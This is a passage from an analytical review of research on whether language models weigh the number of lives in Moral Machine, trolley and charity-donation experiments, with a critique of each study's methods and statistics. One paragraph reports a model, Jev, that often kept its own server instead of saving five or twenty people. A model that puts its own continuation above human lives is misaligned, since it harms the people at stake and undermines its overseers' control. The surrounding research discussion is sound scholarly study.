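| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
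| o1-mini, a reasoning model | about 1.0 | almost always |
| Gemini models | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70–90% |
| Some small models | below 0 | under 50% |

Ahmad and Takemoto give the human effect as 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others, both higher than the average of about 0.5. A likely reason is that Takemoto's earlier graphs compared each model's average with the human effect for four extra characters, which is larger than the human average. If the later study did the same, it overstated the human preference for saving the larger group and understated the gap between people and GPT-4.

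### Other languages and other wordings

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) did not find a preference for the larger group in GPT-3.5 in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. They used the website's own descriptions in ten languages and told each model that it was a self-driving car. GPT-3.5 Turbo and both sizes of Llama 3 leaned towards sparing the *smaller* group, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant preference. Vida and colleagues suspect that Takemoto's prompt, which asked for the "better" case, pushed the models towards saving more people, but they did not test this.

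Another possible explanation for Llama 3 70B, the model with the strongest preferences, is that it often typed the number of the group it meant to save and the researchers read that number as the group to hit. The prompt told the model only to choose a scenario. Such a misreading would reverse the model's apparent preferences, and the model also appeared to spare pets over humans and people of low status over people of high status, the opposite of the human pattern. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't fit every factor, since the model had little preference about age. Asking the model to say in words who dies would test it.

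Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, avoided this ambiguity by having each model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". They tested 19 models in 107 languages and presented every dilemma in both orders. Their dilemmas about numbers set one to five characters against a different number of the same type, such as two girls against four. They report the share of choices that spare the larger group, so 0.75 on their scale matches an effect of 0.5.

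Few of the 19 models came close to human preferences overall, and the match was about as good in minor languages as in major ones. This measure combines six factors, so a model could score poorly and still take the number of lives into account.

Oh and Demberg (2025) raised the most serious challenge to the early results in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that Takemoto's program had not balanced how often each option spared the larger group. When they ran it, "Case 1" spared the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 number dilemmas, or 75 per cent. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the dilemma, would therefore score 0.50, almost exactly the human effect, while one that always answered "Case 2" would score −0.50 and appear to prefer more deaths.

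Llama 2 (7B) came close to this second pattern. Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's result for the model, including the preference for saving more people. When they relabelled the options in the same dilemmas "(A)" and "(B)", the model either refused or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all its measured preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg also tested models on a balanced set of dilemmas. The small OLMo models chose almost at random on many of the factors, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 (70B) showed fairly consistent preferences on several. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 per cent of Llama 2's answers, 38 per cent of Mistral 7B's, 36 per cent of Llama 3 8B's and 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's.

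Some of those changes are due to chance, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so even an identical prompt would sometimes get a different answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, chance probably accounts for no more than about half of the 20 per cent, since just adding separator marks to the prompt changed 11 per cent of its answers. The percentages also cover all the dilemmas, including ones about sex or fitness where a model may have no firm preference.

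Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This conclusion is convincing for small models but goes too far for GPT-4 on the number factor. Always choosing one label would have produced an effect of only 0.50 in the unbalanced dilemmas, and GPT-4 scored above 0.9, so its answers must have depended on the contents of the dilemmas.

### What the scaling law measures

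In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). About 95 per cent of the models were released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models had preferences closer to those of people. The fitted law is D ∝ S^(−0.10), where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters, so the distance is about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models.

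Reasoning models were closer still. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent at one billion parameters but only about 9 per cent at 100 billion.

Because D combines all nine factors, the law does not show that larger models give more weight to numbers of lives. D is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences between the model's effects and the human ones. Suppose two models match people exactly on the other eight factors. One always spares the larger group, for an effect of 1.0, and the other ignores numbers, for an effect of 0. If the human effect is 0.5, both models have a D of 0.5. The first model could lower its D by sparing the larger group less often.

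Some of the trend may also come from models' habit of picking one label. The study generated its dilemmas by the 2023 method and does not mention correcting the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found. With unbalanced dilemmas, a small model with this habit gets large false effects on several factors, which makes its measured preferences differ greatly from people's. If the habit is weaker in larger models, as Oh and Demberg's results suggest, the difference would shrink with size even if the models' moral preferences stayed the same. Takemoto has released the nine effects for every model, so other researchers could check how the number factor alone changes with size.

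### Why models look more uncompromising than people

Takemoto described the 2023 models as more "uncompromising" than people because several effects were much larger in the models. This description fits GPT-4's answers about numbers, but it is less clear that GPT-4 weighs numbers more heavily than a typical person does.

The human effect is an average across 2.3 million people, while each model's effect comes from one model answering thousands of times. Suppose half of all visitors always spare the larger group and the other half decide entirely by who is crossing legally. The first half have an effect of 1 and the second half 0, so the population's effect is 0.5, even though everyone in it follows a fixed rule. The effect would also be 0.5 if everyone spared the larger group three times in four. GPT-4 would look extreme compared with this second population, but it would answer much like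 half the people in the first.

The published human data could help separate these possibilities, because each full session contained two number dilemmas. If everyone spared the larger group with probability 0.75, independently each time, 56 per cent of visitors would spare it in both dilemmas. If three-quarters of visitors always spared it and the rest never did, the figure would be 75 per cent. A model should be compared with the spread of individual preferences, which the average does not show.

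The score also depends on the temperature used to sample a model's answers. A model with a 55 per cent chance of choosing the larger group in every number dilemma would score 0.10 at a temperature of one but 1.0 at a temperature of zero. Vida et al. and Jin et al. both used a temperature of zero, so their results show which option a model favours but not how strongly.

Takemoto's 2023 study used the default settings, so a zero temperature can't explain GPT-4's preference for the larger group. Near-deterministic sampling can make a consistent tendency look absolute, but it can't create a preference. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, showed no clear preference at temperature zero.

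Takemoto offers two explanations. One is that training rewards models for confident predictions. The other is that much of the training text comes from Western countries, where people have a stronger preference for saving more lives. The second explanation can't account for most of the gap, because even the most individualistic countries score far below GPT-4's 0.9.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the idea that confidence is part of the answer. The experiment used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model's network, while models answered Moral Machine dilemmas. This made the models' choices more uncertain overall and brought them significantly closer to human preferences.

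Total uncertainty combines how unsure each altered version of a model is with how much the versions disagree. Only the disagreement rose noticeably, and this rise accompanied the improved match to people. In effect, dropout turned one model into a group of slightly different models, which is fairer to compare with a group of people. But the improvement is partly mechanical, because any disturbance that pulls an effect of 0.9 towards zero also brings it closer to 0.5, whether or not the model's priorities have become more human.

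Differences in presentation, by contrast, probably widen the measured gap between models and people. Models read a full description of each dilemma, while most visitors saw only drawings. Visitors who clicked to read the description showed larger effects, so people who had all read the text might have answered somewhat more like the models.

The forced choice may exaggerate preferences in both people and models. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the forced choice created much of the apparent human wish to treat people unequally by age, sex or wealth. Their objection is weaker for numbers, because a visitor can favour the larger group on the grounds that every life counts equally. However, the website has no neutral option, so it cannot record the answer of someone who agrees with Taurek and would flip a coin.

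On this evidence, the high effects show that models like GPT-4 and o1-mini very consistently prefer the larger group, but not that they value lives more than people do. The consistency matters in practice because if many people consult the same model about such a choice, nearly all will get the same answer, whereas human advisers would disagree with one another.

### What the average hides

Very different value functions can produce an effect of 0.5. The table compares three imaginary choosers who face all ten pairings of unequal groups of one to five people equally often. The first has a rule of sparing the larger group but breaks it a quarter of the time, whatever the numbers. The other two use the logistic choice rule, one with a linear value function and one with a logarithmic one, and the noise is set so that each has an average effect of 0.50.

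| Dilemmas | Rule with lapses | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pairings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One extra person | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Two extra people | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Three extra people | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Four extra people | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Two people against one | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Five people against four | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Splitting the results by the number of extra people reveals the fixed rule, because its effect stays flat, but barely separates the linear chooser from the logarithmic one. Telling those two apart requires holding the number of extra people constant while changing the size of both groups. Five against four and two against one both differ by one life, so the linear chooser treats them the same, but the logarithmic chooser responds to the ratio, which is higher in two against one.

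Awad and colleagues plot the effect of group size on people's choices separately for one, two, three and four extra characters. Takemoto's 2023 study and Oh and Demberg do the same for models, but Takemoto's discussion covers only the average effect.

The human results suggest that the effect levels off as the difference in group size grows. Awad and colleagues note that the effect for two extra characters matches the overall average, and differences of one, two, three and four characters were equally common. If the effect had risen in equal steps, the average would have fallen midway between the effects for two and three extra characters.

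This is weak evidence for diminishing sensitivity, because probabilities level off as they approach 1 even when value is linear. For the linear chooser in the table, though, the average across the four sizes would be 0.59, noticeably above the 0.53 for two extra people. The flatter human pattern could come from a population in which some people always spare the larger group and others respond to the size of the difference.

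The responses from Takemoto's 2023 study are public, so researchers could compare how those models choose between two people and one with how they choose between five and four, without running a new experiment. They would learn little about the most decisive models, such as o1-mini, because always sparing the larger group is consistent with any value function that increases with the number of lives. Testing such a model would require dilemmas in which another consideration can outweigh numbers. For example, researchers could measure how many extra people it takes before the model sacrifices someone crossing legally to save a group crossing illegally. Even then, groups of at most five could not show whether the model treats 1,000 lives as a hundred times as important as 10.

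## When saving more people means killing some

In the Moral Machine, a car will kill one of two groups, and the respondent chooses which. In other dilemmas, people will die unless someone kills others who would otherwise be safe. A model that refuses to kill one person to save five may give little weight to the four extra lives, or it may give them full weight and still object to killing. Researchers often call the willingness to kill in these cases "utilitarian", but it differs from scope sensitivity.

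The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people, measures agreement from 1 to 7 with two kinds of statements, some about helping strangers impartially and others about harming some people to help more. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on it, all now old. Eleven answered the statements about harm consistently, and ten of those scored below the human average of 3.31, with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowest at 1.53. But most of the models endorsed impartial help more strongly than people did. The statements don't vary the number of lives, so the scores can't show whether a larger number would change the models' answers.

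### Three response curves

A researcher can find that out by keeping the dilemma fixed and changing how many people are saved for each person killed. A chooser may refuse at every ratio, act at every ratio, or switch from refusing to acting at some threshold. The table gives the probability of acting under each pattern, with three thresholds for the choosers who switch. The choices of those who switch are noisy, and their odds of acting are (ratio ÷ threshold)².

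| Saved : killed | Always refuses | Always acts | Switches at 1:1 | Switches at 5:1 | Switches at 1,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1:1 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| 5:1 | 0% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| 10:1 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0% |
| 1,000:1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10,000:1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A chooser who acts at every ratio of people saved to people killed would kill ten people to save one, which makes no sense as a way of saving lives. Someone who counts every life the same and has no special objection to killing switches from refusing to acting at 1:1. In an experiment that stops at 10:1, a chooser with a threshold of 1,000:1 refuses every time, just like one who would refuse at any ratio.

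Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. An absolutist deontologist would not kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. *Threshold deontology* holds that the prohibition on killing gives way once enough lives are at stake. On this view, pushing a man off a footbridge might be wrong to save five people but permissible to save a million.

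A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, killing is wrong when 999 people are in danger but permissible when 1,000 are. Defenders can reply that the prohibition on killing has a large but finite weight. The case for acting grows a little with each life, and the verdict changes once that case outweighs the prohibition. This explains the sudden change, but not how large the weight should be.

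The reply also expresses the view as a formula, in which the chooser acts when v(saved) is greater than λ × v(killed), where λ is the extra weight on killing. A chooser with no special objection to killing has a λ of 1, a threshold deontologist has a larger λ, and no finite λ is large enough for an absolutist.

### People who refuse to trade

Some people say they would never trade certain things, such as human lives, for anything else. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these *protected values* express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. If the rule forbids killing, the number of people saved is irrelevant. They therefore predicted *quantity insensitivity*, meaning that people with a protected value would respond less to the amounts at stake.

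The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* describes a test case in which a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Participants decide whether to redirect it to a second camp, which would save more people but cause deaths in the first. Someone who follows a rule against causing deaths may refuse, no matter how many people are in the second camp. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found a weak tendency for people with protected values to be less concerned about how many harmful acts a choice involved.

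Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that a person who refuses every trade seems to treat the protected thing as having infinite utility, and that it isn't clear this is coherent. Taken literally, it would mean giving up everything else for the smallest chance of protecting that thing. An absolute rule about one's own actions is easier to make sense of, and it is compatible with any value function. Someone could refuse to kill one person to save a thousand and still think, when choosing whom to rescue, that a thousand lives matter a thousand times as much as one.

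Later work suggests that the insensitivity depends on how researchers ask. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) measured preferences in two ways. One method reproduced the earlier result, but the other found that people with protected values were *more* sensitive to quantity than people without them. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected approval of a harmful decision when people judged it alone, whereas total harm mattered when they judged both options together. A refusal in one format is therefore weak evidence of an absolute rule.

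People also respond to the ratio directly. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) varied the ratio in dilemmas about killing, while some participants had to hold other information in mind or answer quickly. More people accepted the killing when it saved 500 lives than when it saved five. The mental load and time pressure made people less willing to accept it when it saved five lives, but not when it saved 500. On average, then, people seem closer to accepting killing once it saves enough lives than to rejecting it absolutely, although an average can hide a minority who never accept it.

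### Levers and footbridges

Most tests of models have used only one ratio, five saved for one killed. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It uses 27 trolley problems from an online game that publishes its visitors' votes. The game opens with the standard case, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five, and 73 per cent of 15.3 million votes were for pulling. The next problem has four people on the side track instead of one, and 68 per cent of 14.6 million votes were for pulling.

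Cutting the net gain from four lives to one lowered support by only five points. A single noisy value function explains this badly, because the logistic choice rule, fitted to the two results, implies that about two-thirds of visitors would pull the lever even if the same number died either way. This holds whether the value function is linear or logarithmic. It is more plausible that the population is mixed, with most people pulling whenever it saves anyone on balance, about a quarter never pulling, and a few changing their answer. The visitors chose to play a comic game, and they saw the problems in a fixed order, so some may have pulled the second time to be consistent.

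Every model that Ding and colleagues tested pulled the lever in both problems, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Killing four people to save five is the more informative case, because a model that needed five people saved for each one killed would have refused. For levers, these models' threshold seems to lie below 1.25:1, close to the linear benchmark. But the researchers demanded an answer "without evasion" and recorded only one yes or no per model and prompt, so a slight preference looks the same as a firm one. They also didn't test whether models would pull a lever that kills five to save four, which would have identified any model that always pulls.

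Most models refuse to kill one person to save more people when the killing is more direct. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models pulled the lever to divert the trolley and one declined to choose. In the footbridge case, six of the eight refused to push someone off the bridge, one declined to choose, and Gemini pushed. All five of the 2026 models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* permitted pulling the lever, but only Gemini 3 Flash permitted the push.

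DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 said that pushing the stranger would treat that person merely as a means. But both permitted diverting the trolley in the loop case, where the track leads back to the five and only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Diverting it also uses that person as a means, so the reason the models gave doesn't explain both answers. These dilemmas appear in many textbooks, and the models may also be repeating the standard verdicts.

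*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that the number of lives at stake doesn't explain why models choose differently in the lever and footbridge cases. It tested ten small and medium-sized models on four dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All ten pulled the lever in over 90 per cent of runs. On the footbridge, nine of them refused to push in more than half of their runs, even when the prompt ranked minimising harm to humans as the highest rule. The models followed that rule far less often when it meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs. Since the numbers were the same in all four dilemmas, a low value on the four extra lives can't explain why the models refused in some and not in others.

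Singh and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which is plausible, though they didn't compare models before and after it. They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that models are better at obeying prohibitions than at comparing total harm. Models scored higher on lists of rules that put avoiding direct harm first than on lists about total harm, but the researchers warn that scores on different lists aren't comparable. A model that does the arithmetic perfectly but won't push anyone would also score badly on total harm.

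### How wording changes the answer

Himmelreich's results for GPT-4o on the lever case depended heavily on the prompt. He also varied the wording of the footbridge dilemma, to test a 2025 claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that OpenAI's reasoning models are more utilitarian than its other models. The table shows how often each model endorsed pushing in 100 runs in March 2026. For the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, any refusals are in brackets.

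| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dilemma, asks "Should I push?" | 0% | 7% | 2% (86%) | 5% (55%) |
| Same, with "No" offered before "Yes" | 0% | 0% | 2% (52%) | 6% (28%) |
| Describes the scene, asks "Should I push?" | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% (30%) |
| Names the dilemma, asks if pushing is permissible | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% (3%) |

The results from prompts that described the scene support the claim about reasoning models, but when the prompts asked whether the act was permissible, GPT-4o-mini looked the most utilitarian of the four. The difference may arise partly because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. In the lever case, all four models endorsed pulling the lever in at least 94 per cent of runs when the prompt described the scene, so reasoning made little difference there.

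GPT-4o-mini also shows how a tendency to say yes can make a model seem to accept a sacrifice. It answered yes in all 100 runs when Himmelreich asked whether to pull the lever. When he reversed the question so that yes meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered yes in 91.

A model that refuses to act isn't necessarily following a rule against killing. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs choices with probabilities instead of text. In one dilemma, pulling the lever would save five people and sacrifice only the model's own server, so nobody would be killed. Jev's average score for pulling was 0.69 with one prompt and 0.39 with a shorter one that put the loss of the server first. With twenty people in danger, Jev still kept the server in 16 of 48 versions of the prompt, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never did.

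### Why five to one is not enough

Even if wording made no difference, a five-to-one dilemma couldn't measure scope sensitivity. Suppose a model sacrifices one person to save five in exactly half its runs. If its value function is linear, v(5) is five times v(1), so λ must be 5. If it follows the square-root curve, v(5) is only 2.2 times v(1), so λ must be 2.2. A strong objection to killing with full sensitivity to numbers therefore produces the same answer as a mild objection with weak sensitivity. Researchers learn even less from a model that always pulls the lever, just as they do from one that always spares the larger group.

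Varying the ratio shows whether the model responds to numbers and where it switches, but doesn't fully separate the two explanations. For a power curve with exponent α, the model switches at a ratio of λ^(1/α), which is the same for many pairs of λ and α. Researchers could first estimate α from rescue choices that involve no killing, perhaps with uncertain outcomes, and then use the sacrifice dilemmas to find λ.

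### Ratios in text and in pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* varied the ratio in seven steps between 1:10 and 10:1. The researchers used nine dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a vaccine policy. Each dilemma had eight versions, which differed in whether the harm involved direct force, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the chooser benefited. To isolate the effect of the numbers, the researchers gave all characters in a scene the same colour and held their other traits fixed. Six models answered yes or no to 2,105 scenarios in three formats: text, a picture with the dilemma written inside it, and the model's own description of that picture.

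| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | Rises from about 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.35 at every ratio |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rises | Nearly flat |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Rises | Flattens less than the 8B model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises | Nearly flat |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Rises | Still rises |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Near 0.1, almost flat | Near 1.0 at every ratio |

Most models responded to the ratio in text, but several stopped responding to it in pictures. The curves from the models' own descriptions mostly resembled those from text, so the extra detail in the scenes doesn't explain the flattening. LLaVA had the most clearly flat curves in both formats, almost always refusing in text and almost always acting in pictures.

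The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a probability of 0.6 on the S-shaped curves means that the model acted in about 60 per cent of the scenarios at that ratio, not in 60 per cent of repeated runs. A model that switches abruptly in each dilemma, but at different ratios, could still produce a smooth curve. Only five of the nine dilemmas covered all seven ratios, so the mix of dilemmas also changes along the curve. Each ratio also combines different group sizes, such as five against one and ten against two. A linear chooser with no special objection to killing would find ten against two easier, while a logarithmic chooser would treat them the same. The combined curve can't show which one a model resembles.

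A flat curve in pictures might mean that the model failed to take in the numbers, or that it took them in and gave them no weight. To rule out reading failures, the researchers asked the models to transcribe the text in the pictures, and every model was at least 95 per cent accurate in these scenarios. So the models could read the numbers when told to transcribe them, but this doesn't show that they used the numbers when deciding or that they could count the people drawn in the scene.

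Llama seems to lose information about several details when a dilemma is shown in pictures instead of text, which is different from placing less value on lives. If its text curve is logistic in the logarithm of the ratio, its average probability of acting across the seven ratios is about 0.32. A model with the same overall willingness to act that couldn't distinguish the ratios would act with about that probability at every ratio, and Llama's picture results lie between 0.30 and 0.35. In separate scenarios with equal numbers on both sides, Llama also responded less to how the harm happened. Using someone as a means cut its odds of acting by about a third in text but made almost no difference in pictures.

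The same explanation fails for LLaVA. If it had only lost the numbers, its willingness to act would have stayed near 0.1, but in pictures it acted almost every time. The researchers suggest that pictures bypass safety training that developers applied mainly to text, and that they trigger something like people's fast, intuitive judgments. The bypass could explain why LLaVA stopped refusing, although its developers did little safety training. A general tendency to answer yes to pictures would produce the same result. Reversing the question, as Himmelreich did, would test for that tendency.

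The models whose curves only flattened have yet to be asked to state, immediately before answering, how many people each choice would kill. If a model's counts are right and its curve stays flat, it has the numbers but gives them no weight. If the S shape returns, the model can weigh the numbers but doesn't pick them out of a picture without being prompted.

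## Judging one number alone or two side by side

The dilemmas in the last two sections showed both numbers at once, such as one person on one track and five on the other. In the survey about birds, each respondent saw only one of the numbers. Psychologists call it *joint evaluation* when people judge two options side by side, and *separate evaluation* when they judge one option without seeing the other. People sometimes reverse their ranking of two options between joint and separate evaluation, so a model could look sensitive to numbers in one kind of test and insensitive in the other.

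### Why a number is hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the newer-looking dictionary with 10,000 entries tended to offer more. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

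Hsee calls a feature hard to evaluate when people can't tell how good it is without a comparison. The *evaluability hypothesis* holds that such features count for less in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation. In another of Hsee's experiments, students set salaries for two programmers, one with more experience in an unfamiliar computer language and one with better grades. Students who saw both gave the more experienced programmer $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one gave the more experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

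If the hypothesis is right, people should respond more strongly to a lone number once they know the range it comes from. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) tested this on 294 students. Each student saw a university applicant's score on one exam they had never heard of, then rated the applicant's potential from 0 to 10.

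| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Ratings rose by 0.7 points from the lowest score to the highest when students knew nothing about the range, and by 5.3 points when they knew it. The flat first row therefore doesn't show that students thought exam results were unimportant. Hsee and colleagues similarly explain that offers for birds were flat because few people know whether 2,000 bird deaths is a lot. They cite a study by Frederick and Fischhoff in which people who valued several quantities were much more sensitive to scale than those who valued only one.

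Evaluability is a less complete explanation when the numbers are human lives. An exam point means nothing on its own, but most people have some idea of what it means to save one person, and they could multiply that by the number of people saved. Evaluability may explain why they don't, but it doesn't show that their answers are reasonable.

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation, or judging options side by side, usually leads to better decisions because it exposes plain mistakes. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes favoured a set of 24 intact dishes over a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Hsee and colleagues make an exception for goods that people later use without the alternative there to compare. A buyer may choose ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better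 in the shop, then notice only the ugliness at home.

This exception has no obvious counterpart in a rescue, because the people saved benefit just as much whether or not the rescuer compares them with another group. Joint evaluation could still exaggerate a difference by drawing attention to it. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments alone don't show whether either mode is reliable.

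### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, found a similar reversal with gifts to sick children. They paid students at the Hebrew University 20 shekels for another task, then invited them to donate towards a life-saving drug. Some students read about one child and others about eight, but the drug cost 1.5 million shekels in both cases. When the children had names, ages and photographs, the average gift was 10.71 shekels for one child and 5.03 for eight. Without those details, the averages were 6.59 and 8.17, which is not a reliable difference.

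This result is harder to defend than the flat gifts in the Swedish experiments on compassion fade, because here the same money would save eight children instead of one. The cost per child doesn't seem to explain it. When Kogut and Ritov made the drug eight times as expensive for the group, hypothetical gifts still averaged 38.62 shekels for one child and 27.85 for eight.

In the next experiment, 185 students considered one of the children, the other seven, or both cases together:

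| How students judged | Average gift to one child | Average gift to seven |
|---|---|---|
| One case alone | 9.50 | 5.60 |
| Both cases, free to give to either or both | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Both cases, allowed to give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 |

Of the 62 students who had to choose, 43 picked the group. Among those who could split their money, 20 of the 37 who gave anything divided it equally. Seeing both cases didn't make students more generous. Even in the forced choice, they gave 7.58 shekels in total, less than the 9.50 students gave to one child alone.

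These groups were small, with about 30 students judging each case alone, and later studies of the advantage of one child over a group have had mixed results. The broader preference for named victims, the identifiable victim effect, is also in doubt. Its best-known demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Maier and colleagues tried to repeat it in 2023 with hypothetical donations and found no effect. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in their results, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. Real donations might give a different result, but we can't assume that a model that strongly favours named victims shares a large human bias.

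### Sixteen models and five dollars

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested the effect on 16 models in March and April 2026, with 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. The prompts told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. In the basic experiment, the donation would go to Save the Children. One text described a named child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali at risk of starvation, and the other gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

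Raiyan reports the results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two average gifts divided by the typical spread of individual gifts. A positive d means the model gave more for the named child. The table gives d for nine of the models, across all runs and at each of the two temperatures.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
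| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.53 |
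| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Across all 16 models, Raiyan reports average gifts of $4.06 for the named child and $3.79 for the statistics, an effect size (d) of 0.22. Raiyan calls this about twice the human effect, citing a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley that found a d of 0.10 for a single victim. But the appendix gives a d of 0.24 at temperature 0 and only 0.10 at temperature 0.7, the setting used for three-quarters of the answers. The headline averages are also higher than those at either temperature, so they probably leave out many of the answers. The results therefore don't establish that models show a larger effect than people.

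The $5 limit distorts the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time, so the experiment can't show which appeal either one favoured. The effect size d can also be large when a model's answers barely vary, even if the difference in dollars is small. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30, but its average gifts differed by only five cents.

This problem undermines Raiyan's main evidence that training models to follow instructions amplifies the effect. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B has a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the version without that training. But the trained version gave 99 cents more for the named child, and the untrained version gave 86 cents more. Most of the difference in d comes from the untrained version's more scattered answers. The $5 limit may hide a larger difference, since the trained version always gave the named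 child the maximum.

Raiyan also suggests that reasoning models reverse the effect. DeepSeek-R1 did, but Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reason before answering, both favoured the named child. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B each favoured the named child at one temperature and the statistics at the other, so neither showed a stable preference.

The number of independent answers is much smaller than the number of runs. Raiyan ran five versions of each text ten times per model at temperature 0.7. If the ten runs had varied freely, the average gifts would have ended in many different numbers of cents, but almost all are exact multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if each version got the same whole-dollar gift all ten times. For example, GPT-5.2's d of −1.57 is what would result from gifts of $2, $3, $3, $3 and $4 for the named children and $3, $4, $4, $4 and $5 for the statistics, each repeated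 ten times.

On this reading, GPT-5.2's score at that temperature is based on ten different prompts rather than a hundred independent answers. A standard significance test on ten such gifts gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could plausibly be due to the wording of the stories. Kimi K2.5, which has the highest d, gave only 35 usable answers in this comparison. The range from 1.56 to −0.85 suggests that models differ, but it isn't a reliable ranking of them.

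### Gifts as the number of victims grows

Another of Raiyan's experiments varied the number of hungry children in six steps, from a single child to 3 million. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, an elasticity of −0.02. Raiyan presents this as psychophysical numbing, or diminishing sensitivity to lives.

But diminishing sensitivity only slows the rise in value as the number of lives grows, and here the gifts fell. If the gifts measured the value of the lives, saving 3 million children would be worth less than saving one. That is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for larger groups that many models show in paired dilemmas, so the gifts must depend on something else as well.

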